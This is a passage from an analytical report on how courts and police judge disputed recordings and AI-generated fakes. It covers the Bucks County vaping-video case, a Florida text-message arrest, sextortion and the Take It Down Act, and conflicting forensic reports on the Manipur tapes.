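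Even this lighter requirement may conflict with Article 67 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, which protects an accused person from any reversal of the burden of proof and from "any onus of rebuttal". If prosecutors play a recording of a commander ordering a massacre, and he must explain why it might be fake before the judges will examine it closely, he seems to be rebutting their evidence.

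Dashti answers that the requirement affects only whether the recording gets extra scrutiny, not guilt. The accused must give a reason for his challenge but need not prove it. If his reason is inadequate, he can still argue that the recording deserves little weight, and the prosecution must still prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors would face the same requirement when they challenged his recordings. Dashti compares the requirement to an existing rule that makes the defence give notice of an alibi, which nobody treats as a duty to prove innocence.

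The answer is persuasive when a recording is one piece of evidence among many, but less so when it is nearly the whole case, because the judges' view of its authenticity then comes close to deciding guilt. The comparison with an alibi is also imperfect, because a defendant knows where he was on the day, while the signs of tampering are usually in files that the prosecution holds. The plan is therefore fair only if the defendant gets early access to the original.

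Dashti accepts that judges could make the second stage too strict. If they refused to hear an accused person until he produced expert evidence, they would come close to imposing the burden that Article 67 forbids. Matthewman expects most challengers in American courts to need an expert or a direct witness, so his version would bring many defendants close to that burden.

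## Harassment cases in which the police misjudged the evidence

Rules of evidence apply only once a case reaches a judge, but in a harassment case a police officer usually judges the recording first and may make an arrest long before any hearing. Police in Pennsylvania decided that a video was a deepfake, though it was almost certainly genuine, and accused a local mother of making it. In Florida, the authorities accepted text messages as genuine and jailed a woman who says her former boyfriend fabricated them.

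### The vaping video

In the summer of 2020, girls on a competitive cheerleading squad in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, began getting messages from anonymous numbers. One message told a girl to kill herself. In July somebody sent her and her coach a short clip in which she seemed to vape. The squad banned vaping, so she could have lost her place. She told police that she had never smoked and that somebody had altered the images.

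Police traced the numbers to the home of Raffaela Spone, whose daughter was on the same squad, and arrested her after a search. On 15 March 2021 the district attorney, Matt Weintraub, told reporters that Spone had used AI to fabricate images of her daughter's teammates. He said anyone with a smartphone could do the same by downloading an app.

The police had very little evidence that the video was a deepfake. According to The Daily Dot's *Case against ‘deepfake mom’ falls apart after prosecutors backtrack*, they never found the video file and had only Spone's phone recording of the clip playing on what looked like a laptop. Weintraub had seemed to suggest that investigators analysed metadata, but the recording's metadata would describe the phone that made it, not the original video. The arresting officer had sworn that a program had mapped a still image onto an existing video. He later said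 that he had relied on his "naked eye", and he testified that he had no training in spotting deepfakes.

People who make or study deepfakes doubted that the clip was fake as soon as they saw it on television. Henry Ajder, a British specialist, pointed out that the girl's hand, the pen and the smoke all passed in front of her face, and that her face moved out of the frame, all of which face-swapping software of the time handled badly. But the experts could not prove that the clip was genuine, because filming a screen can hide traces of editing.

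The police would have learned more from a few phone calls to witnesses than from any study of the picture. In 2023 Gizmodo reported a sworn statement by another cheerleader, who said she had watched a friend film the clip at a sleepover and that Spone's daughter was in the room too. The witness's mother said she had called the district attorney's office after the press conference to say that parts of the story were untrue. The police had never contacted the family, although they were using a message about this girl as evidence.

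At a hearing in May 2021, prosecutors admitted they could not confirm that anyone had falsified the video. Weintraub conceded that the original assessment "may not end up being accurate".

### What remained of the case

Spone's messages could be harassment whether or not the images were fake. A genuine clip sent to a girl's coach from an untraceable number can frighten the girl as much as a forged one. In March 2022 a jury convicted Spone on three misdemeanour counts for sending the anonymous texts, and the court gave her three years' probation. Prosecutors had also accused her of forging the images, but they could not prove it.

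Prosecutors withdrew three further counts, all for cyber harassment of a child, which contained the deepfake allegation. Gizmodo dates the withdrawal both to the hearings of May 2021 and to the first day of the trial. The date matters because Spone's lawyer argues that jurors kept hearing the deepfake story after prosecutors had dropped it, and that it influenced their view of the remaining charges.

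The girl's claim looks like a false denial, and it was far more successful than any politician's denial in the experiments. She had said on television that she expected nobody to believe her, because there was video proof. People believed her largely because a district attorney repeated her claim. Nobody has shown that she planned any of this, and a teenager getting abusive messages had obvious reasons to panic.

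Spone had to show that a recording was real. Her lawyers asked to see the supposedly doctored images, but according to her lawsuit the girl had disposed of the phone that held them and the police had not kept copies. By the lawsuit's count, more than 6,000 articles linked Spone to deepfakes. Her lawyer said she received death threats, needed treatment for post-traumatic stress and could no longer work in her field. In January 2023 she sued Weintraub, the officers and the girl's family for defamation. Weintraub's lawyers answered that such suits would let defendants go after prosecutors whenever charges failed. The law professor Delfino thought Spone had a strong claim.

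The girls lost too. Someone had repeatedly sent embarrassing pictures of them to their parents and coaches, and the girl in the vaping clip moved to a squad in another state. When the deepfake claim failed, people had a reason to doubt the rest of her complaint, most of which was true. According to Spone's lawyer, the arresting officer had asked several of the girls for their social media passwords. The officer later pleaded guilty to possessing child sexual abuse images in a separate case.

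### A text message in Florida

Melissa Sims called the police in Collier County, Florida, in November 2024 after a dispute with her boyfriend. She says in Pradelli and Mettendorf (2026), *No one verified the evidence*, that he ransacked her home and that she then saw him slap himself in the face. He told deputies that she had punched, scratched and kicked him, and they arrested her for battery. A judge ordered her to have no contact with him.

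Some time later, officers arrested Sims again when she came to court for a hearing, WFTV reports. They had text messages in which she seemed to contact and insult him. Sims says he made the messages with AI. She spent a day or two in jail (reports differ) and faced up to a year.

An unnamed woman from Naples, in the same county, told LaGrone almost the same story in *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail as courts struggle*. She said nobody could show the metadata or the original message, and that "everything was a screenshot". Her former boyfriend denies creating the text.

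Sims's claim that AI made the messages is therefore unproven. A forger could do it without AI by saving a second phone's number under her name, texting himself from that phone and taking a screenshot of the conversation. A detector would find nothing wrong with the screenshot, because it would be an unaltered image of messages that were really sent, though not by her.

Simple checks could have exposed such a trick. An officer could have checked the number behind the name in the conversation on the man's phone, looked for the same messages on hers, and asked the phone company whether her line had sent anything at that time. Sims says the company's records later proved the messages were not hers. Such records are good evidence about ordinary texts, but they do not normally list individual messages sent through internet services such as WhatsApp.

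The authorities arrested Sims first, and her lawyer needed eight months to get the charge dropped. She refused a plea offer on the original battery charge, and a jury acquitted her of it in December 2025. Sims says a judge had doubted that anybody would knowingly send a message that could get them arrested. That reasoning helped her, but it would be dangerous as a general rule, because people under no-contact orders do send such messages and could all make the same argument.

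Rob D'Ovidio, who teaches AI forensics at Drexel University, told Pradelli and Mettendorf that investigators should "distrust until we verify". That advice would have kept Sims out of jail, but it would not have helped in Pennsylvania, where the officers were too quick to call a genuine clip fake. Both investigations went wrong because the police accepted what a complainant told them about a file without examining the original or asking anyone else. Detection software would not have replaced those checks. When D'Ovidio gave one AI-made photo to three well-known detectors, their estimates of the chance that it was synthetic ranged from 1% to 62%.

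### Evidence at a protective-order hearing

Many abuse disputes reach a civil judge before a criminal one. A protective order, also called a restraining order or injunction, forbids one person from contacting or approaching another. In most American states, a judge can issue a temporary order after hearing only the person who asks for it, and then hears both sides within a few weeks. This second hearing may last only minutes. Often neither side has a lawyer, and hardly anyone has an expert witness. The evidence is mostly screenshots, photographs and voicemails, and the judge has to decide which account is more likely to be true.

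Suppose a woman shows the judge a screenshot in which her former husband threatens to kill her. He says he never sent it and that anybody can make one with AI. The federal draft rule would not apply in a state court, and in a hearing this short the judge may just weigh his word against hers. If the judge believes a false denial, she goes home unprotected. If he is telling the truth and loses, he may have to leave his home and his children, and one more forged message could get him arrested, as Sims says happened to her.

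People can be wrongly accused without AI either. In Local 10's *South Florida woman says casual dating connection led to years-long stalking ordeal* (2026), a woman describes how a man she had briefly dated accused her of sending thousands of messages from fake phone numbers and got a stalking injunction against her. She denied sending them, but a judge at first ruled against her. When a number belongs to nobody, it is hard to test a denial, whether it comes from a real stalker or from someone who has been framed.

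A judge without an expert can still check much of the evidence if both people have brought their phones. A real exchange of texts normally leaves a copy on each phone, so she can ask both people to open it and then compare the numbers, dates and surrounding messages. She can listen to a voicemail in the inbox where it arrived. If the two sides still disagree, she can leave the temporary order in place for two weeks, which keeps the applicant protected while they get the phone company's records. Each of them has to take another day off work, but they lose much less money that way than they would spend on an analyst.

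These checks will sometimes fail the person telling the truth. Someone who leaves an abuser may replace her phone to stop him tracking it and keep only screenshots, and he can delete his side of the conversation. An abusive partner may also know her passcode and send a message from her phone. Both phones and the company's records would then confirm a message she never wrote, and only evidence of who was holding the phone could help her.

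In family court, the same screenshots can decide who gets custody of a child. There is no jury, so the judge who rules on whether to admit a screenshot also weighs it. Excluding it has less effect than it would in a jury trial, because the judge has already read it.

Some complainants fabricate evidence. LaGrone reports that a woman in St Petersburg, Florida, used AI to create a photo of a man whom she accused of burgling her home and raping her. She admitted to police that she had lied, and a court found her guilty. Investigators will become warier after such a case, and LaGrone describes pressure on them to trace every image to its source. Tracing is sensible when the police do it, but an officer who won't take a report until the victim has traced the images harms genuine victims.

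### Proving that an image is fake

The burden of proof reverses when the target of a fabricated image wants the law to punish the person who spread it. That person can say that the image is real, and the target or the prosecutor must then show that it isn't. In a criminal case they must show this beyond reasonable doubt, and Weintraub's evidence fell far short of that standard.

New Hampshire's law, *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, took effect in January 2025. Prosecutors must prove that the item is a deepfake, which must involve a digitally altered face, body or voice. They must also prove that the accused knowingly made or spread it to embarrass, harass, entrap, defame, extort or otherwise harm the person depicted. Satire and parody are exempt. If the deepfake leads to the target's arrest, whoever used it commits a separate felony and must pay the target's legal costs.

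Such a clause in Florida law would have helped Sims, but New Hampshire's wording probably would not have, because a forged text message contains no face, body or voice. New Hampshire's statute does not cover the kind of forgery that is easiest to make and most common in disputes between former partners.

Jaxen Cole, a motorcycle stunt rider, was the first person to stand trial under New Hampshire's deepfake law. Prosecutors said he had posted police body-camera video of himself with an officer's voice altered so that the officer seemed to praise his riding. A jury acquitted him on both counts in September 2026, as Martin reported in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, took the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated. But the dispute before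 the trial was over whether the video was protected. Cole's lawyer told The Laconia Daily Sun that it was satire or parody, which the statute and the constitution protect, and the police had the original footage to compare it with.

Jurors don't have to explain their verdicts, and proof that a recording is fake may not persuade them to convict. Steven Kramer, the consultant behind the cloned Biden calls, admitted arranging them, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

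Most targets have no equivalent of the police's original footage. When a forger alters an existing video, somebody may find the source and compare the two. An image generated from scratch has no source, so the target must show that the event it depicts never happened. She might have an alibi, or a scar or tattoo that is missing from the picture.

Sometimes a confession spares the police from having to judge whether the material is real. Police questioned James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed at least six women with AI-generated sexual material, two days after one of the women complained, and he admitted sending it, Court Watch reports. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to publishing "digital forgeries", among other charges, in what may be the first conviction under the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 (ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted*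 gives the prosecutors' account). The act also makes it a crime to publish genuine intimate images without consent, so a defendant gains less by claiming that a picture is real.

A target who sues has to pay for the proof herself, unless a lawyer takes the case for a share of the damages. The rapper Megan Thee Stallion sued a blogger, Milagro Cooper, over a sexually explicit deepfake video and accusations that she had lied in court. Law360's *Fla. Jury Rules In Favor Of Megan Thee Stallion Over Deepfake* (2025) reports that the trial took eight days and the jury deliberated for about two more. Jurors found Cooper liable for defamation and for promoting an altered sexual depiction, and awarded $75,000. Legal fees for ten days in federal court could easily exceed that, and few people whose former partners post such a video could afford to sue.

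## Sexual extortion: whether "it's a fake" protects the victim

Many people who face a fabricated sexual image never get as far as a lawsuit, because the image comes with a demand. Sexual extortion, or sextortion, means demanding money, images or acts by threatening to release intimate images, real or fabricated. The moral case for falsely claiming that AI made a genuine image is strongest here, because the lie helps the victim, who did nothing wrong.

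### The argument that fakes make blackmail worthless

Paying a blackmailer makes sense only if people would believe the pictures he threatens to publish. Some argue that once any teenager can make a convincing nude of any classmate, a real one proves nothing, so the victim can dare the blackmailer to publish it and then say it is a deepfake. This idea is sometimes called "blackmail inflation", because each new fake lowers the value of genuine pictures, much as printing money lowers the value of existing notes.

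This follows from Chesney and Citron's reasoning, in which the liar's dividend depends on what the public knows about fakes, not on whether the liar deserves to escape. The dividend could help a woman whose former partner kept her photographs, a gay man in a country that would imprison him, or an official whom a foreign intelligence service has filmed in a hotel room. A bolder version of the argument is that if fakes become so common that there is one of everyone, people will stop caring about nudes, and even a picture that everyone believes is real will do little damage.

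The argument works only if most of the harm comes from people believing the picture is real. The victim, who is usually frightened and alone, must also expect, when the threat arrives, that people won't believe it.

### Elijah Heacock

Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old from Glasgow, Kentucky, died by suicide on 28 February 2025. Somebody had sent him an AI-generated nude image of himself and demanded $3,000 to keep it from his friends and family, according to CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes*. His parents knew nothing about it until they found the messages on his phone. The Courier Journal's *'The enemy has upgraded'* (2025) reports that he had sent $50, and that FBI officials told the family he had probably been a target of sextortion.

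The county sheriff's office confirmed that it was investigating the death, according to The Manchester Enterprise's *Officials investigating possible sextortion case after teen's death*. The FBI, which does not discuss open investigations, would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The public evidence that AI made the pictures is the account of his parents, who had dealt with the investigators. His mother told the Courier Journal that the family knew it "for a fact".

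If they are right, he could have truthfully said the picture was fake, which is more than the argument about blackmail inflation requires, and the threat still worked. Nobody can know what he thought, and suicide seldom has a single cause. But the argument assumes that a victim weighs how an audience would react, and he had very little time and nobody advising him. His friends and family had no chance to tell him that they would not believe the picture, or would not care. His mother contrasted the $3,000 demand with the $30,000 the family faced in funeral and medical bills.

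Even before AI, blackmailers could extort people without a real recording. For years, scammers have sent mass emails claiming to have hacked the recipient's webcam and filmed them watching pornography. Usually no recording exists, but some people pay anyway.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US tip line for child sexual exploitation, tells children to get help before they decide whether to pay. It warned in June 2026 that paying "rarely stops blackmail" (NCMEC, 2026). Its helpline is 1-800-THE-LOST, and anyone in crisis in the United States can call or text 988.

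### A model of the harm

Some of the harm from a release comes whatever people believe. Classmates pass the picture round, strangers write to the victim about her body, and the image turns up when somebody searches for her name. The rest depends on belief, as when parents think their son sent naked pictures to a stranger, or a husband thinks his wife had an affair. Let D be the harm that comes regardless, R the further harm if everyone believes the picture, and b the share of the audience that does. Then:

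harm = D + b × R

Suppose, using invented numbers, that D is 40 and R is 60, so the worst possible release scores 100. Before convincing fakes existed, perhaps 95% of the audience would have believed a genuine picture, and the harm would have been 97. If awareness of fakes cuts belief to 70%, the harm falls to 82. The victim is better off, but the blackmailer still has a serious threat. Even if nobody believed the picture, the harm would still be 40.

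Someone who has never posed for such a picture used to be safe, because a blackmailer had nothing to release. If half the audience believes a fabricated image, he now faces a harm of 70, nearly five times the 15 that each victim with a genuine picture gains.

The split between 40 and 60 is a guess, so the table includes other splits. The last column shows how many victims with genuine pictures would have to benefit to offset the harm to one new target.

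| Harm that depends on belief | Genuine picture, 95% believe it | Genuine picture, 70% believe it | Fabricated picture, 50% believe it | Victims needed to offset one new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 99 | 94 | 90 | 18 |
| 60 of 100 | 97 | 82 | 70 | 4.7 |
| All of it | 95 | 70 | 50 | 2 |

The argument is strongest in the bottom row. It probably applies better to the official in the hotel room, whose main fear is that his superiors will believe the film, than to a schoolgirl.

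Under the model, a victim who calculated coldly would pay no more for silence than the harm of release multiplied by how far a payment lowers the chance of release. If paying lowers that chance by 10 percentage points, silence is worth 9.7 when 95% of people would believe the picture and 8.2 when 70% would, a drop of about 15%. The blackmailer can make up that loss many times over by threatening more people if he no longer has to coax a picture out of anyone and can use a photo from a school sports page instead.

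### How realistic the invented numbers are

The belief figures of 70% and 50% are close to the shares of Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers who still relied on a filmed confession, genuine or fabricated, after being warned that it was a deepfake. A victim's own denial would probably persuade strangers less than such a warning, but it might persuade her parents more.

*Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021), a survey of American adults, is the best evidence on the harm a deepfake does even when viewers know it is fake. Participants judged pornographic deepfakes made without consent to be extremely harmful, and labelling the video as fictional did not make it seem less wrong. The label did make deepfakes that were not pornographic seem less wrong. In a follow-up study, people rated making and spreading a pornographic deepfake as harmful as spreading a genuine intimate video, and slightly more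 blameworthy. Both studies recorded onlookers' opinions of hypothetical cases, not victims' experiences, but they suggest that the disclaimers that help a politician would do much less for someone in a sexual image.

Giving genuine and fabricated pictures the same fixed harm of 40 is also debatable, because a genuine picture exposes the victim's own body, and often somebody she trusted has betrayed her. If the fabricated picture's fixed harm were only 20, the new target would face 50 instead of 70, still more than three times what a victim with a genuine picture gains.

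Nobody seems to have measured how victims fare when they call a genuine picture fake. Fakes exist whether or not a victim wants them to, so lying may be his best move, but it carries risks that the model doesn't include. The blackmailer usually has the conversation in which the victim sent the picture, although a screenshot of a chat is deniable too. A former partner's friends may have seen the picture years ago. The victim also has to keep up the lie with the people whose support he most needs. And an abuser can be convicted on the basis of his own recording, as Revanna was, but if the victim has publicly called the recording fake, the defence can quote him.

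### What the 2025 figures show

Reports to NCMEC suggest that deniability has not made extortion less common or less profitable as image generators have spread. The tip line received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. Part of the rise may come from a 2024 law that obliges technology companies to report online enticement, the category that includes sextortion. Most victims still face a genuine picture, judging by NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, which describes offenders who pose as someone else, persuade a teenage boy to send a nude and immediately demand money.

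Complaints to the FBI give the argument more support. The table uses the extortion totals from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its internet crime centre.

| Year | Extortion complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 48,223 | $74.8 million | $1,550 |
| 2024 | 86,415 | $143.2 million | $1,660 |
| 2025 | 89,129 | $122.5 million | $1,370 |

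Extortion complaints rose by only 3% in 2025, and the average loss fell by 17%. Excluding people aged 60 and over, the average fell from about $1,600 to $850, while for the older group it tripled to about $6,000. Younger people know more about deepfakes, so perhaps more of them now refuse to pay. But a few very large payments can swing these averages, and more people may now report a threat without having paid. The complaints also include threats unrelated to sex, although CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion reports that year.

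Among the extortion complaints, 1,764 (about 2%) mentioned AI. Their average loss was about $1,670, compared with $1,370 for the rest, so they do not look like failed blackmail. Some of them probably did not involve nudes, since the FBI also warns of criminals who alter photographs to make a relative look kidnapped.

The 2% figure counts against critics of the argument. There are about 50 other complaints for each one that mentions AI, so the invented numbers favour deniability, because 50 people gaining 15 each outweigh one who loses 70. But many of those 50 face no intimate picture, and some victims may not know, or may not mention, that AI made an image. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud likewise do not realise how much AI was involved. The count also leaves out fabricated nudes that come with no demand, such as those that pupils make of their classmates with "nudify" apps.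 Most importantly, the gain of 15 exists only if belief has fallen by 25 points among the people whose opinion the victim fears.

Money is a poor measure of the harm to children. People aged 17 or under made 5,151 extortion complaints to the FBI in 2025 and reported losing $468,831, about $91 each. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have taken their own lives after financial sextortion. CBS News reported an FBI estimate of at least 20 such deaths among young people since 2021. Neither figure shows how many of the images were fabricated.

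Two other numbers are easy to misread. CBS News put sextortion reports at more than 500,000 in a year, but that matches NCMEC's 2024 total for all online enticement. In 2025 NCMEC counted 1.4 million enticement reports, of which more than 80,000 concerned sextortion. It also counted 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI. More than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in AI training data and gave no details that could identify an offender or a victim. NCMEC says more than 182,000 of the rest involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images, and those offences need not involve blackmail.

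Surveys can reach victims who never report. NCJTC's *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026), a flyer for people who train police, says that nearly three in four victims faced a threat to distribute explicit images or personal information. The figure appears to come from Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual exploitation. The flyer's definition of sextortion covers real, stolen and AI-generated images. That is sensible for an officer taking a complaint, because the first steps are the same for all of them.

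### A law that does not ask whether the picture is real

A victim's legal options in the United States used to depend heavily on whether the image was real. Many state laws against "revenge porn" covered only genuine images, while a defamation suit requires a falsehood. A victim therefore had to say whether the picture was real or fake, and the person who posted it could claim the opposite.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers both real and fake images. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, subject to conditions about privacy and harm that are looser when the person is a child. Threatening to publish such an image in order to intimidate, coerce or extort is also a crime, so prosecutors do not have to wait for publication.

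Whether the image is genuine still makes some difference under the Act. Threatening to publish a genuine image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, but the maximum is 18 months if the image is what the Act calls a digital forgery. A fake meets that definition only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from a genuine image, so a crude fake would fall outside it. An openly labelled fake might too, even though Kugler and Pace's participants thought a label made no moral difference.

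The duty to remove images is the part most useful to victims. A platform that receives a valid request must take down the image, and any identical copies it knows of, within 48 hours. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that the person shown did not consent to its publication. The person making it does not have to say whether the image is real. So a boy who sent a picture of himself and a boy whose picture was made with an app can make the same request, and neither has to lie or hire an expert. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, said in a video message that it applies "whether the images are real or fake".

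Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act began on 19 May 2026, when the grace period for platforms ended, and the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints. The removal duty covers most sites and apps built around user posts, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the possible penalty at $53,088 per violation and suggests that platforms number each request so that victims can track it. The agency had written to at least 15 companies before the deadline, according to Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. It later announced that it had warned 12 firms that offer nudify tools and seemed to have no process for removal requests. Since September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) has also given instructions for people whose requests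 have gone unanswered for 48 hours.

Forty-eight hours is a short deadline for a company. In 2025, before the duty applied, platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove material after a notice from NCMEC. But a victim's whole ordeal may last one evening, and the clock starts only after publication, when the blackmailer has already carried out his threat. He can also send the picture straight to the victim's friends instead of posting it on a public site, and the Act does not apply to email services. NCMEC reports that offenders increasingly move conversations to private and encrypted apps, some of which report little or nothing.

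Because victims don't have to prove anything, the process is also easy to misuse. Platforms that remove an image in good faith are safe from lawsuits even if the request was wrong, so they have little reason to refuse. A man who appears in a genuine recording of a sexual assault could ask a site to remove it because he never consented to its publication, without claiming it was a deepfake.

### Help before and after a release

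NCMEC runs a free service, also called Take It Down, that can be used before an image appears online. It creates a hash of a sexual image taken when the person was under 18 and gives it to participating platforms, which use it to find and remove copies. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions covering more than 273,000 images and videos. It works best against a blackmailer who holds a few genuine pictures, because one who fabricates them can make another in seconds, and the new image's hash will not be on the list. The Act's duty to remove identical copies has the same weakness.

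Catching the blackmailer would help both kinds of victim, but there are few investigators for the number of cases. In June 2026, four agents in Tennessee were trying to identify and locate more than 150 child victims, according to the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation (2026). Kentucky made sextortion a felony soon after Elijah Heacock's death, which gives prosecutors a clearer charge but doesn't add police staff.

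Some victims pay private firms instead. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation and its chief executive at the request of the FTC (2026). The agency alleges that the company misled people into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. Newsroom America's *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026) reports that the company allegedly charged customers thousands of dollars each for services it did not provide. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. If they are, some victims who refused to pay a blackmailer paid the company more than Elijah Heacock's blackmailer demanded.

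## The Manipur tapes: a leaked recording and conflicting laboratory reports

Unlike a victim of sextortion, a whistleblower wants the recording to be heard, but may be in danger if anyone learns who made it. Keeping the source secret makes a recording easier to deny. In August 2024, a recording leaked from Manipur, a state in north-east India. In it, a voice said to be that of the chief minister, N. Biren Singh, implicated him in ethnic violence. His government said the recording was doctored. Two years later, after five laboratory reports, nobody had settled whether the voice was his.

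### The meeting and the denial

Fighting broke out on 3 May 2023 between the Meitei, the majority in the Imphal valley, and the Kuki-Zo tribes of the surrounding hills. It killed more than 250 people and displaced tens of thousands, according to Newsreel Asia (2026), an Indian news site. Singh is a Meitei and belongs to the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which also governs India.

Another news site, The Wire, obtained a 48-minute recording in July 2024. It waited to publish until it learned that the official commission of inquiry into the violence also had the audio. In one passage the speaker says that India's home minister, Amit Shah, told him to stop using bombs, and that he then told his own team to use them covertly. In another he claims to have brought insurgent groups together with police commandos. The Kuki Organisation for Human Rights Trust asked India's Supreme Court for an independent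 investigation, saying that Singh admits on the tape to having "fuelled insurgency and protected those who looted the arms".

When excerpts first circulated on 7 August, the state government denied that the voice was Singh's and called the recording "doctored". These are different claims, because an impostor can be recorded without any editing, and an edited recording may still contain the real speaker. Scroll's *Manipur* reported that police also called the clip doctored and said people were spreading it to incite communal violence. None of these statements, as reported, blamed AI, but listeners could infer its use, as they could with Revanna's "morphed" videos.

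The Wire could not establish who was speaking. But people who said they had attended the meeting, at the chief minister's official residence, confirmed its date, subject and contents, and some told The Wire that the voice was Singh's. They refused to be named because they feared for their safety. If they are telling the truth, their accounts are better evidence than any analysis of the file, but a court cannot question unnamed witnesses.

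### The private laboratory's report

In November 2024 the Supreme Court of India told the trust to file material indicating that the clip was authentic before it would consider the trust's arguments (*Kuki Organization for Human Rights Trust versus Union of India*, 2024). The trust gave Truth Labs, a private laboratory in Hyderabad, two USB drives, one with the recording and one with Singh's speeches. A retired police superintendent with 25 years' experience of digital evidence led the work.

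Newsreel Asia's *Analysis of Independent Forensic Report on ‘Manipur Tapes’* (2025) describes how the examiners checked the recording for edits. They first examined the file's headers, where editing can leave repeated or missing entries, and found no repeats. They then checked for stops, starts and sudden changes in the background, both by ear and in plots of the sound's loudness and frequencies. They found some changes in noise and tone, which they attributed to movement of the recording device, but no abrupt breaks. The examiners called the audio "a continuous recording" in their report, according to The Hills Journal.

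To identify the speaker, Truth Labs chose words that occurred both in the recording and in two YouTube videos of Singh, compared how pitch and loudness rose and fell, and found very similar patterns. In January 2025 it reported a 93% probability that the speaker was the same, and a likelihood ratio of 13.28.

These two figures express the same result, since 93 divided by 7 is about 13.3. The ratio is safer to quote, because it becomes a 93% probability only for someone who put the chance at 50% before the test. Someone who started at 10% should end at about 60%, and someone who started at 90%, perhaps because they trusted the unnamed participants, should end at about 99%.

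A ratio of 13 is moderate evidence about the speaker's identity but very little evidence that the voice wasn't cloned. Two commercial clones scored higher in the Czech study, although the examiner there used a different method, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. A clone is still unlikely because the audio is long, has several speakers and is mostly in Manipuri, which few voice generators could have handled well in 2024.

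### Four government reports

In February 2025 India's Supreme Court asked for the findings of a government laboratory, the Central Forensic Science Laboratory in Guwahati, rather than rely on a report that one side had commissioned. By 19 August the judges were complaining to the government of "wishy-washy answers". They said the laboratory had been trying to authenticate the clip when they had asked only whether two voices matched, according to The Wire. Six days later, the court noted that Guwahati had reached no clear finding on the voice and sent the case to the National Forensic Sciences University (NFSU) in Gujarat. This time it asked whether anyone had edited the clips and whether the same person was speaking in all of them.

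The NFSU's first report, dated October 2025, reached the parties in November. LiveLaw's *Manipur Audio Tapes Tampered, Can't Say If Voice Matches* (2025) quotes a judge reading from it in court. The report found that four exhibits showed signs of modification, were not the original source recording and were not "scientifically fit for forensic voice comparison", so the laboratory gave no opinion on the speaker. Without a comparison, the report could not show that the voice was not Singh's, although the Tribune's *Manipur violence* wrote that it "virtually" cleared him.

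After reading the report, the trust told the court that the Manipur police had sent the laboratory four clips lasting 30, 88, 36 and 107 seconds, according to LiveLaw's *Manipur Police Sent Edited Clips For Forensic Analysis* (2025). The clips total 4 minutes and 21 seconds, about 9% of the recording that the trust had filed in full ten months earlier. In December the judges said they were a "little disturbed".

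The government's lawyer, Aishwarya Bhati, said that the authorities had received the full recording only after that hearing, despite repeated efforts to get it. Prashant Bhushan, representing the trust, replied that the petition had always included a transcript of all 48 minutes and that nobody had formally asked his side for the audio. The two sides had met in court about ten times by then, and either could have arranged for the audio to be handed over. In January 2026 the Supreme Court of India ordered a test of the full 48-minute recording.

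That produced the third government report, in March 2026. Yadav reports in *Manipur violence*, for Bar and Bench, that the NFSU found the clip had been edited but found no deepfake or AI-based editing. It still could not say whether the clip was authentic or whether the voice was Singh's. The judges asked why the laboratory could not at least compare the untampered parts. Bhati answered that no such parts could be reliably identified, because there were signs of processing throughout the clip.

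On 30 April Bhushan offered a longer file, which he said was the full recording, 2 hours and 26 minutes, copied directly from the device that made it. The Supreme Court of India told the NFSU to compare it with recordings of Singh that the state of Manipur would supply. The laboratory reported on 30 July. NDTV's *Forensic Report Shows Biren Singh Tapes Were Manipulated* reports that at a hearing on 7 August, Bhati said the longer file also had multiple alterations and asked the judges to dismiss the case and make the trust pay costs. The judges gave both sides the six-page report to study and adjourned. No later ruling has been reported.

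| Report | Material | Was it edited? | Is it Singh's voice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Labs, January 2025 | About 48 minutes | No breaks found | 93% probability |
| Guwahati, 2025 | Clips from the leak | Not clear from the court's order | No clear finding |
| NFSU, October 2025 | Four short clips, according to the trust | Yes | No opinion |
| NFSU, March 2026 | 48 minutes | Yes, but no AI editing found | No opinion |
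| NFSU, July 2026 | 2 hours 26 minutes | Yes, according to the government's lawyer | Not reported |

### How the reports can mostly be right

"Altered", "not his voice" and "made by AI" are separate findings, and a recording can fit the first without fitting the others. A genuine tape is altered when someone cuts six minutes from it, sends it through a messaging app that compresses the sound again, or runs it through a noise-reduction program, but the voice on it is still real. A laboratory that looks for signs of processing will find them in all of these files, while one that compares pitch patterns may still recognise the speaker.

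The NFSU also judged that the comparison samples, recordings of Singh from India's public broadcaster, Doordarshan, were modified, though nobody disputes that the voice in them is his. The laboratory may well have been right, since broadcasters routinely adjust sound before transmission. But a test that finds alterations even in undisputed samples can show that a file is not an untouched original, and it gives very little evidence about whether somebody forged it.

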